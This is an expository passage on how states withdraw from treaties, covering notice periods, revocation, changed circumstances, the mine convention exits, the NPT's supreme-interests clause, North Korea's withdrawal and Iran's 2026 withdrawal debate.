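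In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed, without debate, to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of the WHO, explained in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* that an organisation can suspend the vote only of a state that it still regards as a member. Although the legal question was unresolved, the departure led the WHO to cut its planned base budget by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and to lose nearly a quarter of its staff.

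Argentina, which also announced its departure in 2025, is a clearer test of Article 56 than the United States because it had reserved no right to leave. The Director-General's report concluded that members have no general right of withdrawal, relying on the drafting history of the constitution, the WHO's refusal to accept the Soviet bloc's withdrawal, and Article 56. The American reservation arguably supports this, since Congress would not have needed one if every member could leave. Argentina could answer that the Assembly, by accepting the reservation, showed that WHO membership is not by nature permanent.

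Paraguay proposed that the Assembly recognise Argentina's withdrawal. Germany and others preferred to take note of the matter and leave it open. According to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, the compromise took note of Argentina's letter and declared further action undesirable "at this stage". The members did not decide whether Argentina was free to leave.

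### Fundamental change of circumstances

A state that has no implied right to leave may still claim under Article 62 that circumstances have changed fundamentally. *Customary International Law and Withdrawal Rights in an Age of Treaties* (Bradley and Gulati, 2011) describes this as a fallback that states typically have even where a treaty gives no general right to withdraw. This claim is much harder to establish than an implied right to leave, because the state must prove that the circumstances were essential to the parties' consent, that the change was unforeseen, and that it has radically transformed the state's obligations. A state cannot use Article 62 to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary.

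Waldock noticed that states which renounced peace treaties or boundary settlements almost always either relied on a plea of this kind or alleged error or coercion. He thought that by doing so they implicitly admitted they had no ordinary right to leave.

The International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case shows how demanding the test is. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 over environmental concerns, and in May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end six days later.

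The treaty had no exit clause, and the Court found no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal. They had set up a lasting arrangement for joint investment and operation. Hungary argued that circumstances had changed because communist rule had ended in both countries, the project had become less profitable, and environmental knowledge and law had advanced. The Court rejected all of this:

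- The political conditions of 1977 were not so closely tied to the purpose of the project that they formed an essential basis of consent.
- The project's profitability might have fallen, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations radically.
- New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseeable, and the treaty had provisions that allowed the parties to take it into account.

The Court added that pleas of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases. The fall of both countries' political systems did not qualify, so an ordinary change of government or a rise in costs is very unlikely to.

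The Court also found that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty by diverting the Danube on its own. Even so, it held that the treaty was still in force between Hungary and Slovakia, which had replaced Czechoslovakia as a party, and told them to negotiate how to carry it out. It accepted that building the dam at Nagymaros no longer served a purpose, and Hungary never built it.

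## Notice periods

Withdrawal clauses most often require six or twelve months' notice, according to Helfer. Hungary, by contrast, gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that their Danube treaty would end. A state may still revoke its notice of withdrawal before the notice period ends.

### Between the notice and the exit

Article 67 of the Vienna Convention requires a notice of withdrawal to be in writing. If the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed it, the other parties may ask the person delivering it for proof of authority. Under most treaties, the state sends its notice to the depositary, which informs the other parties. But the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, requires a departing state to notify the depositary, every other party and the UN Security Council, and to explain its reasons in full.

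The unit of time can also affect when a notice period ends. If a depositary receives a notice on 27 June, a six-month period ends on 27 December, but a 180-day period ends on 24 December.

During the notice period, the departing state must keep paying its dues and admitting inspectors, and the others must keep giving it the benefits of membership. Even after it leaves, it remains responsible for anything it did wrong during that period. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, gave notice in May 1998 that it was leaving the American Convention on Human Rights, because rulings under human rights treaties had made death sentences almost impossible to carry out. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines complaints under the convention, later held that it could still judge the government's actions before that date, even if their effects appeared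 only afterwards. Helfer thinks that rules like this discourage governments from leaving a treaty in order to break it the next day.

The notice period also gives the parties time to negotiate. In 1975 the United States gave the International Labour Organization the required two years' notice, complaining that the organisation had become too political. It left in November 1977 and rejoined in 1980. The threat may have worked, but it took longer than the notice period. Helfer's earlier account agrees with these dates, but the lecture *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) says in a note that the ILO changed its policies before the two years were up and the United States stayed.

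### Taking back a notice

Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. It does not need the other parties' consent, even if they have begun to prepare for its departure. The Biden administration revoked a notice in this way when it cancelled the first American withdrawal from the World Health Organization.

South Africa and Gambia both revoked notices to leave the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty requires a year's notice. South Africa gave notice in October 2016 because, it argued, members' duty to carry out the court's arrest warrants conflicted with the immunity that international law gives a sitting head of state. In 2015 it had let Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, visit without arresting him, despite a warrant from the court.

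The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, challenged the notice in South Africa's High Court. The constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties before they bind the country, and the court held that the government also needed parliament's approval before giving notice to leave one. The court ordered the government to revoke the notice, and the government did so on 7 March 2017, about seven months before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

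Without the notice period, the ruling that South Africa's government had broken the constitution might have come too late to keep the country in the International Criminal Court (ICC). Helfer cites the legal scholar Mark Villiger, who argues that other states normally have to accept a government's word that it has authority to act. South Africa could therefore have left the ICC under international law despite the constitutional breach. Giving notice also did not release South Africa from responsibility for its earlier failure to arrest al-Bashir, and in July 2017 the ICC's judges ruled that it had breached its duty to arrest him.

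An election led Gambia to revoke its notice, as a High Court ruling had in South Africa. President Yahya Jammeh's government gave notice in November 2016, Jammeh lost the election the following month, and the new government revoked the notice in February 2017. Burundi, which had given notice in October 2016, did not revoke it and left a year later.

Whether Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies is less clear when a treaty sets out its own exit procedure without mentioning revocation. Lawyers disagreed about this after the United Kingdom gave notice under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which allows up to two years to negotiate the terms of departure. One side argued that a specific procedure replaces the general rule. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2018 that the United Kingdom could revoke its notice without the other members' consent,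 as long as the revocation was unconditional.

If a government can easily revoke its notice of withdrawal, it might abuse that right by giving notice, extracting concessions, revoking the notice a day before it expires and then starting again. Each new notice begins a new full period, however, so the government would never get closer to leaving. It could gain more if a treaty let it pause the period and resume it later, as North Korea claimed to have done under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

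### How long negotiators make the period

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), the best-known study of notice periods, uses the same sample of 142 agreements, 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. Where a clause required notice, the period was usually twelve or six months.

Koremenos and Nau attribute the differences in length to the problem that a treaty addresses. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that notice periods tend to be longer where there is an "enforcement problem", meaning that each party would gain by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs. Suppose two countries on a narrow strait agree to treat their sewage. Each would save money by dumping its own waste while its neighbour kept the water clean. If one left without notice, the other might already have paid for a treatment plant that was no longer worth having. A year's notice would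 at least allow the remaining country to postpone building its next plant.

Researchers have found that treaties more often have long lock-in periods when there is a "commitment problem", meaning that a government wants to bind its successors. A government might do this to attract foreign investors.

Most of the 142 agreements have only two parties, which limits what the study can show about larger treaties. The notice period protects a single partner in a two-party treaty, whereas in a treaty with 160 parties it gives the others time to decide whether to withdraw too. Helfer suspects that exit clauses are also more common in treaties with many parties. Estimates of their frequency vary. An older survey found them in nearly 90 per cent of treaties registered with the UN between 1967 and 1971, while Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found them in 70 per cent of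 a later sample.

Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, looked only at treaties with three or more parties. They coded the notice periods in 619 environmental agreements:

| Notice period | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 months | just over 25 per cent |
| Exactly 12 months | about 34 per cent |
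| More than 12 months | about 2 per cent |
| None stated | about 36 per cent |

These figures fit poorly with Koremenos and Nau's argument that treaties facing enforcement problems have longer notice periods. Environmental treaties are a standard example of an enforcement problem, because a country can benefit from cleaner air or larger fish stocks without contributing to them. Yet hardly any of these treaties require more than a year's notice. A year may count as long, however, when the common alternative is six months.

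Habit may be another reason. Peacock and colleagues found that a state was more likely to sign an environmental treaty if it had signed others with the same notice period. They suggest that the same legal advisers work on one treaty after another and come to prefer the clauses they know. They also found that states were more likely to sign treaties with notice periods of more than a year, which would suggest that negotiators could ask for longer periods without putting states off. But this second result needs caution, because only about a dozen of the 619 treaties (2 per cent) have notice periods that long.

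The shortest notice periods in major treaties are about three months, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article 1 of the League of Nations Covenant had one of the longest, at two years. It also required a member to have fulfilled "all its international obligations" by the time of its withdrawal.

The Covenant of the League of Nations let a member withdraw after two years' notice, provided it had fulfilled its international obligations. Read literally, this condition could have kept several members in the League indefinitely. Japan gave notice in March 1933, a month after the League's Assembly condemned its conduct in Manchuria. Germany gave notice that October. In March 1935, with seven months of its notice left, Germany reintroduced conscription in violation of the Treaty of Versailles, and the League's Council condemned that as well. The League nevertheless treated both countries as having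 left when their two years were up.

The League of Nations would probably have gained little by insisting that Germany and Japan fulfil their obligations before withdrawing. Both would have remained members on paper, but neither was likely to pay more attention to the League's decisions. A condition that a departing state can meet by paying what it owes is more practical, although the dispute over American dues to the World Health Organization shows that even this can leave a state's membership in doubt.

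### Five departures from the mine convention

The mine convention bans its parties from using, producing, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. In 2025 it had 166 parties, and Russia, China and the United States had never joined.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* cites the growing military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, and says the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister made a similar recommendation in April. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reported that the Finnish and Polish parliaments had approved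 withdrawal by the end of June.

| State | Notice received | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In an explanation of about a page, reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia said that security in the region had deteriorated since it joined the convention in 2004, that Russia's war against Ukraine posed an existential threat to neighbouring states, and that mines could help to slow an invasion if combined with other weapons. It called its withdrawal "limited and proportionate" and promised to keep observing the laws of war, including the duty to take precautions to protect civilians. The convention obliges a government to defend its decision publicly, but gives nobody the power to reject its explanation.

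Many objected to the withdrawals. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said he was "gravely alarmed". Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, told Mines Action Canada (2025) that the treaty exists to limit how states fight if they go to war, so leaving when war seemed possible showed "remarkably bad faith". Supporters of the withdrawals could reply that the treaty limited only one side, since Russia has the world's largest stockpile of these mines.

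The parties held their annual meeting in Geneva in the first week of December, while all five notices were still running, which gave them a chance to persuade the five countries to stay. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that some delegations acknowledged the five countries' security concerns, while others denied that any military benefit could justify the harm to civilians. In the final report, the parties expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this wording was too weak. None of the five countries revoked its notice.

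The notice period kept the mine ban in force for another six months. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to produce mines again but had to wait until they had left the treaty. The Baltic states planned to lay mines along their borders only if fighting broke out, so the delay would have mattered to them mainly if Russia had attacked in the meantime.

Otherwise the notice period seems to have made little difference. In South Africa, the government gave notice first, and its opponents then had time to challenge it in court. Finland and Poland decided on withdrawal in parliament before giving notice, which left much less to reconsider.

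### Leaving during a war

Under the mine convention, a state that is engaged in an armed conflict when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. Several other treaties on weapons and the conduct of war have similar clauses.

| Treaty | Notice | When conflict delays exit | How long the state stays bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | one year | the state is in a conflict when it gives notice | until peace, and until the people the conventions protect have gone free and returned home |
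| Mine convention (1997) | six months | the state is in a conflict when the notice expires | until the end of the conflict |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty (2017) | one year | the state is in a conflict when the notice expires | until it is no longer a party to a conflict |

A state might give notice in peacetime and then be invaded by a neighbour four months later. If the war is still going on when the notice expires, the state stays bound under the mine convention and the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Under the wording of the Geneva Conventions, it could leave on schedule during the war because it was at peace when it gave notice. The last column can also matter when a state makes a separate peace while its allies fight on. That state could leave the nuclear weapons ban treaty, but under the mine convention it might have to wait for the whole conflict to end.

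These clauses prevent a state from dropping the rules just when it most wants to break them, but they also give a state that fears war a reason to leave early. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) argues that the five European states left when they did because they still could. They had seen that Ukraine, already at war, could not. Estonia's official explanation does not mention this motive, and the five might have left anyway because they thought mines were useful. But the clause gave them a good reason not to delay.

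Ukraine ratified the mine convention in 2005. It has used anti-personnel mines against the Russian invasion, and in late 2024 the United States announced that it would supply Ukraine with more. Since Ukraine could not withdraw, it told the other parties in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead.

The convention has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine needed a basis in general treaty law. It could not claim that Russia had breached the convention, because Russia is not a party. Its foreign ministry argued that the circumstances of the war had not existed when Ukraine joined and that nobody could have foreseen them. Delval and Rogers interpret this as a claim of fundamental change of circumstances, which Hungary argued unsuccessfully at the International Court of Justice.

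Ukraine's claim looks weak as well. The convention is meant to restrain the use of mines in war, so a war can hardly have transformed its obligations. The withdrawal clause also covers a party that is fighting when it wants to leave. It makes no exception for large wars, although Ukraine could argue that nobody foresaw an invasion on this scale.

The other parties rejected the suspension at the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. In their final report, they wrote that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to engage with them further. A party could try to sue, but according to Delval and Rogers it would first have to show that the convention entitles every party, even one that has suffered no harm, to demand compliance from every other. Ukraine therefore remains legally bound, but in practice the clause has not stopped it from using mines.

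### When a notice period is long enough

One can judge whether a notice period is long enough by comparing it with the departing state's breakout time and the other parties' response time. Breakout time is how long the departing state needs to build or do what the treaty barred. Response time is how long the other parties need to protect themselves once they know the state is leaving.

If the notice period is longer than the response time, the other parties will be ready before the departing state may lawfully begin the prohibited work. If it is also longer than the breakout time, a state that secretly starts work on the day it gives notice will finish while it is still a party, when any inspectors still have access and the other parties can treat the work as a breach.

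Under a hypothetical treaty, states have dismantled their missiles and stored the parts. Reassembly takes two months, and the neighbours need nine months to install defences. If the notice period is six months, a state that obeys the rules begins reassembly in month six and finishes in month eight, a month before its neighbours are ready. A state that cheats by starting reassembly on the first day of the notice period finishes in month two.

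| Notice period | Neighbours ready | Missiles ready if the state obeys | Missiles ready if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | month 9 | month 8 | month 2 |
| 12 months | month 9 | month 14 | month 2 |

Doubling the notice period solves the first problem but not the second. If a state cheats, its neighbours depend on inspectors to notice quickly, and even then they may be seven months behind. They could do better by lengthening the breakout time, for instance by requiring states to destroy the parts instead of storing them.

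A treaty can also be safe even if it fails the test. If the banned weapon is a submarine that takes three years to build, and neighbouring states can respond in two, they will be ready in time even with six months' notice. The test is strict because the other parties may not know the real breakout time, which a state may have shortened by doing preparatory work that the treaty permits.

The response time can also be misleading, because the remaining parties are still bound by the treaty. If their only adequate response is to build the same missiles, they have to withdraw too. They could give notice the day after the first state does and be free to start building one day after it, but by then the treaty would have collapsed.

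The test suits the mine convention poorly, because the five states wanted mines to use against Russia and the other parties had no need to arm themselves in response. For treaties that restrain rivals, a notice period that was long enough at the start can become too short. If new manufacturing methods cut the time needed to build the submarine from three years to four months, the neighbours would still need two years to respond, and six months' notice would no longer protect them.

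## The "supreme interests" clause in arms control treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 parties. It recognises five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. The others have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. Under Article X, any party may leave with only three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests".

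### What Article X requires

The departing state itself decides whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. It doesn't need a vote of the other parties, a court ruling or the approval of the United Nations Security Council.

The events must also relate to the treaty's subject, nuclear weapons and their spread. A nuclear test by a hostile neighbour would clearly count, and a currency crisis would not, however badly it hurt the country. A conventional invasion by a stronger neighbour is a harder case, because the invaded state might conclude that only a nuclear weapon could save it, even though the invasion itself may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

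A withdrawing state must notify all the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance. Its notice must describe the events "it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests". If a neighbour tested a bomb on 1 March and the state gave notice on 10 March, its withdrawal would take effect on 10 June.

### The 1963 test ban

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed on the formula in Moscow in July 1963, for a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American negotiators wanted a withdrawal clause because China was close to testing a bomb and was not going to sign. They also doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without one. An earlier Western draft had listed events that would justify withdrawal, such as a nuclear test by a state outside the treaty, and had provided for a conference of the parties before any withdrawal.

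The Soviet negotiators did not want a withdrawal clause. They argued that a sovereign state could leave any treaty, so the text did not need to state that right, and a reference to tests by countries outside the treaty would obviously have meant China. The compromise replaced the list with "extraordinary events", dropped the conference and described withdrawal as an exercise of "national sovereignty". China tested its first bomb in October 1964, but no party withdrew.

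The 1963 clause did not require a state to give reasons or to inform the Security Council. The NPT added both requirements. Later treaties kept the central formula but changed the notice period and who must be notified. Some proposed agreements on AI development also copy the formula.

| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban (1963) | three months | the other parties | no |
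| NPT (1968) | three months | the other parties and the Security Council | yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | six months | the other party | yes |
| Chemical weapons ban (1993) | 90 days | the other parties, the treaty's executive council, the depositary and the Security Council | yes |
| Comprehensive test ban (1996, not in force) | six months | the same four | yes |

### Who judges the reasons

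Lawyers disagree about how much the words "if it decides" allow the withdrawing state to judge for itself. On one reading, the state alone judges everything, including whether the events were extraordinary and whether they related to nuclear weapons. On a narrower reading, it alone judges what endangers its supreme interests, but others can check whether the events happened and whether they relate to the treaty's subject. The grammar supports the first reading, but the requirement to state reasons supports the second, because the statement would serve little purpose if nobody were entitled to assess it.

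States must also apply their treaties in good faith, so a government that invented a nuclear threat would be abusing the clause. But the NPT gives no court jurisdiction over disputes about it and has no procedure for cancelling a poorly justified notice. The other parties can call the reasons inadequate and treat the state as still bound. If the state ignores them, the disagreement may continue.

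Article X does not allow the Security Council to block a withdrawal either, but the Council has separate powers under the UN Charter. If it finds that a withdrawal threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions or order the state to give up its nuclear programme. UN members must obey such an order whether or not they belong to the NPT, so the Council can in effect reimpose much the same duties on a state that has left.

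The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. These five are also the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states, so each can protect itself or an ally. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay". It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. No state has given notice since, so the Council has not had to act on its promise.

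### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement with the IAEA into force until April 1992. Inspectors soon found evidence that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, which North Korea said were military.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, which it described as preparation for nuclear war, and the IAEA's demand for access, which it considered biased. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, as depositaries of the treaty, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to its subject. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but did not impose sanctions.

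On 11 June, the day before the notice was due to take effect, North Korea announced after talks with the United States in New York that it was suspending its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". Under a further agreement with the United States in October 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors, and promised to remain a party to the NPT. But it still claimed a special status under the treaty and kept limiting inspections.

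The 1994 agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because 91 of the 92 days of notice had already passed in 1993.

In North Korea's favour, Article X does not prohibit a state from suspending a notice. The United States had accepted a joint statement recording the suspension, and the other parties welcomed it. They also had almost ten years' warning that North Korea might leave.

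But the Vienna Convention only lets a state revoke a notice, and has no rule for pausing one. If pausing were possible, any party could give notice, wait 91 days, suspend it, and stay for decades with the right to leave overnight. The other parties would lose the three months that the treaty gives them to respond. North Korea's reasons had also changed. In 2003 it cited a new IAEA resolution and the Bush administration's hostility, neither of which it could have described in 1993. The treaty requires a state to describe the relevant events three months in advance, so new reasons would seem to need a new notice. Overall, the argument that North Korea had to give a new notice seems stronger.

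Even then it is not clear when North Korea left, or whether it did.

| Interpretation | Date of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| The suspension paused the notice with one day left | 11 January 2003 |
| The suspension revoked the notice, and the announcement of January 2003 counts as a new one | 10 April 2003 |
| The suspension revoked the notice, and the announcement of January 2003 was not valid notice | North Korea is still a party |

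The last interpretation follows from the general rule, as Helfer states it, that an attempt to leave a treaty without meeting its conditions is ineffective. One can object that an announcement claiming immediate effect still gives notice, and that the sensible remedy is to delay the withdrawal until the full notice period has passed. Some lawyers also doubt that North Korea properly informed every other party.

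The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 but could not agree on a statement. North Korea had restarted its reactor by then, and it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after the test, in Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" and "return" to the treaty. The first demand suggests that the withdrawal was still only an announcement, but the second suggests that North Korea had left.

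The parties to the NPT have never settled whether North Korea is still one of them. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that delegations would not have to decide whether to display it. Its status matters legally because if North Korea is still a party, its arsenal is a continuing breach of the treaty, but if it left in 2003, only its conduct before then can be a breach. Either ruling would be awkward for the parties, because they would have to accept either that a state suspected of cheating had successfully left, or that it is still a member and openly has a nuclear arsenal.

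### Three American withdrawals

The United States has left three major arms control treaties since 2001. It observed the full notice period each time.

| Treaty | Notice | Exit | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | missile threats from countries and groups outside the treaty |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russia's deployment of a banned missile |
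| Open Skies Treaty | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russia's restrictions on observation flights |

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When it withdrew from the treaty, the Bush administration argued that other countries, and perhaps terrorists, were acquiring weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and that the treaty prevented the United States from developing a defence against them. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

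Two days after the treaty ended, the United States began work on missile silos in Alaska. Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. Arms control between the two countries did not stop, however, as they had signed a new treaty limiting their deployed warheads three weeks earlier. The longer-term effects are disputed. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

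The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty for the first time. Russia replied that its missile's range was just under 500 kilometres and that American launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

A material breach by one side entitles the other to end a two-party treaty, so the United States did not strictly need the supreme-interests clause. But the clause was easier to use, because it does not require a state to prove a breach. The United States both suspended its obligations because of the breach and gave six months' notice under the clause, so the notice period did not keep the ban in operation. Russia suspended the treaty in return.

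On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The treaty had allowed research but not flight tests, so the United States could do much of the preparation before it withdrew. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but abandoned this policy in August 2025.

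The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and had refused a flight over a military exercise. Unlike the other two treaties, this one does not require a departing state to claim extraordinary events. It requires six months' notice and a conference of the parties within 60 days to consider the effects. The parties held the conference in July 2020. The United States left the treaty, although several European governments that shared its complaints about Russia wanted it to stay.

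The American Congress had also tried to slow the decision by passing a law that required the administration to inform it 120 days before giving notice. The administration disregarded the law, claiming it interfered with the president's powers. Russia gave notice in June 2021 and left that December, while the other 32 parties remained.

The three cases provide little evidence that the supreme-interests test made leaving more difficult. The United States gave its reasons in a few paragraphs, and nobody had the power to reject them. The test may deter governments that cannot find a presentable reason, but there would be little record of such cases.

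### The 25-year term and the 1995 extension

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and other states without nuclear weapons were reluctant to give them up forever while five countries kept theirs. The second paragraph of Article X therefore provided for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force. A majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

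A party could withdraw at any time during the 25 years if it met the conditions in the first paragraph, so the term was not a lock-in period. At the end of the term, the parties could have let the treaty expire, which would have released all of them without anyone having to claim extraordinary events.

At the conference in New York in April and May 1995, Indonesia and Nigeria were among the states that favoured a series of fixed periods. They hoped the need for regular renewal would pressure the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. More than 100 countries, already a majority, sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, which the parties adopted without a vote on 11 May. The decision also bound the states that disliked it, because they had accepted majority rule on this question when they joined the treaty.

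In return, the supporters agreed to a stronger system of conferences every five years, disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. States later disappointed with progress on disarmament could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. They could still withdraw individually, but a state might struggle to describe slow disarmament as an extraordinary event.

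### Proposals to tighten the clause

After North Korea's announcement in 2003, many governments worried that a state could use its membership to acquire nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and then leave to build a bomb. The European Union, Canada and others brought proposals to the review conference of 2005. Most accepted that states had a right to withdraw and tried to raise the cost of using it:

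- All the parties would meet as soon as a state gave notice, to question its reasons and try to persuade it to stay.
- The Security Council would take up every notice automatically.
- A state that had broken the treaty would remain answerable for the breach after it left.
- Safeguards on nuclear material and equipment that it had received as a member would continue.

Iran, Egypt and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected that this would rewrite Article X under the pretence of interpreting it. They also asked why states without nuclear weapons should accept new restrictions while the five kept their arsenals.

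The 2005 conference ended without agreement on substance. In 2010 the final document recorded that "numerous" states held departing members responsible for earlier violations, and that the parties disagreed about how to interpret Article X. The action plan adopted that year contained no steps on withdrawal. The next two conferences failed to adopt final documents because of other disputes, in 2015 over the proposed Middle East zone and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The wording of Article X was unchanged after the 2026 review.

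A formal amendment would be difficult. A majority of all the parties would have to approve it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board, and it would then bind only the states that ratified it. A government considering withdrawal could decline to ratify. Most proposals therefore rely on agreed interpretations or Security Council decisions, which don't need the departing state's consent.

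A compulsory meeting is probably the least controversial of these ideas, but the Open Skies conference is not an encouraging precedent. A meeting could help more if the government giving notice were undecided or using it to bargain, as North Korea apparently was in 1993.

### Iran

Iran has been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war in June 2025, and both countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the second war also damaged nuclear facilities, and that IAEA inspectors have had no access to key sites since the first war. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations. According to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution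 reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the board had last done so 20 years earlier.

On 20 September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a bill to leave the treaty. The IAEA's report cannot have been the only cause, because a member of parliament had mentioned a withdrawal bill in August. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* covers that remark and a new book by the former diplomat Hossein Mousavian, which says Iran's leaders discussed leaving or suspending the treaty in 2019. The institute suggests the idea may therefore be more than a tactic to extract concessions from the United States.

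The bill's author, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, argued that after two attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm, according to the Egyptian newspaper فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). In August, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had said in remarks that AGSI translated that the war had shown membership did nothing to prevent an American attack, and that an atomic bomb was worth more than hundreds of fighter aircraft.

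Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the Iranian parliament's national security committee, opposed leaving the NPT now. According to فيتو, he warned that announcing a withdrawal, or even debating one in parliament, could harm Iran further, and that an announcement might lead countries such as China and Russia to distance themselves to varying degrees. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and said that higher authorities had decided against withdrawal. His concern about Iran's partners seems justified, since Мельникова (2026) reported in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* that neither Russia nor China supported an exit.

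If Iran followed his advice about timing, it would have to build the weapon while still a party, in breach of the treaty. But if it left first, it would reveal its intentions at least three months before it could lawfully start, and Israel and the United States might well use those months to attack. For a state in this position, the notice requirement gives other countries a warning but also creates a motive to cheat.

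Iran had not given notice by 23 November 2026. That day the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran remained a party and that he knew of no decision to leave, according to Ayna.az's *Rəsmi Tehran* (2026). РИА Новости's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said parliament had registered several withdrawal bills and could pass one urgently when the leadership agreed. Three weeks earlier, Rezaei had said that Iran could leave if the attacks began again, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

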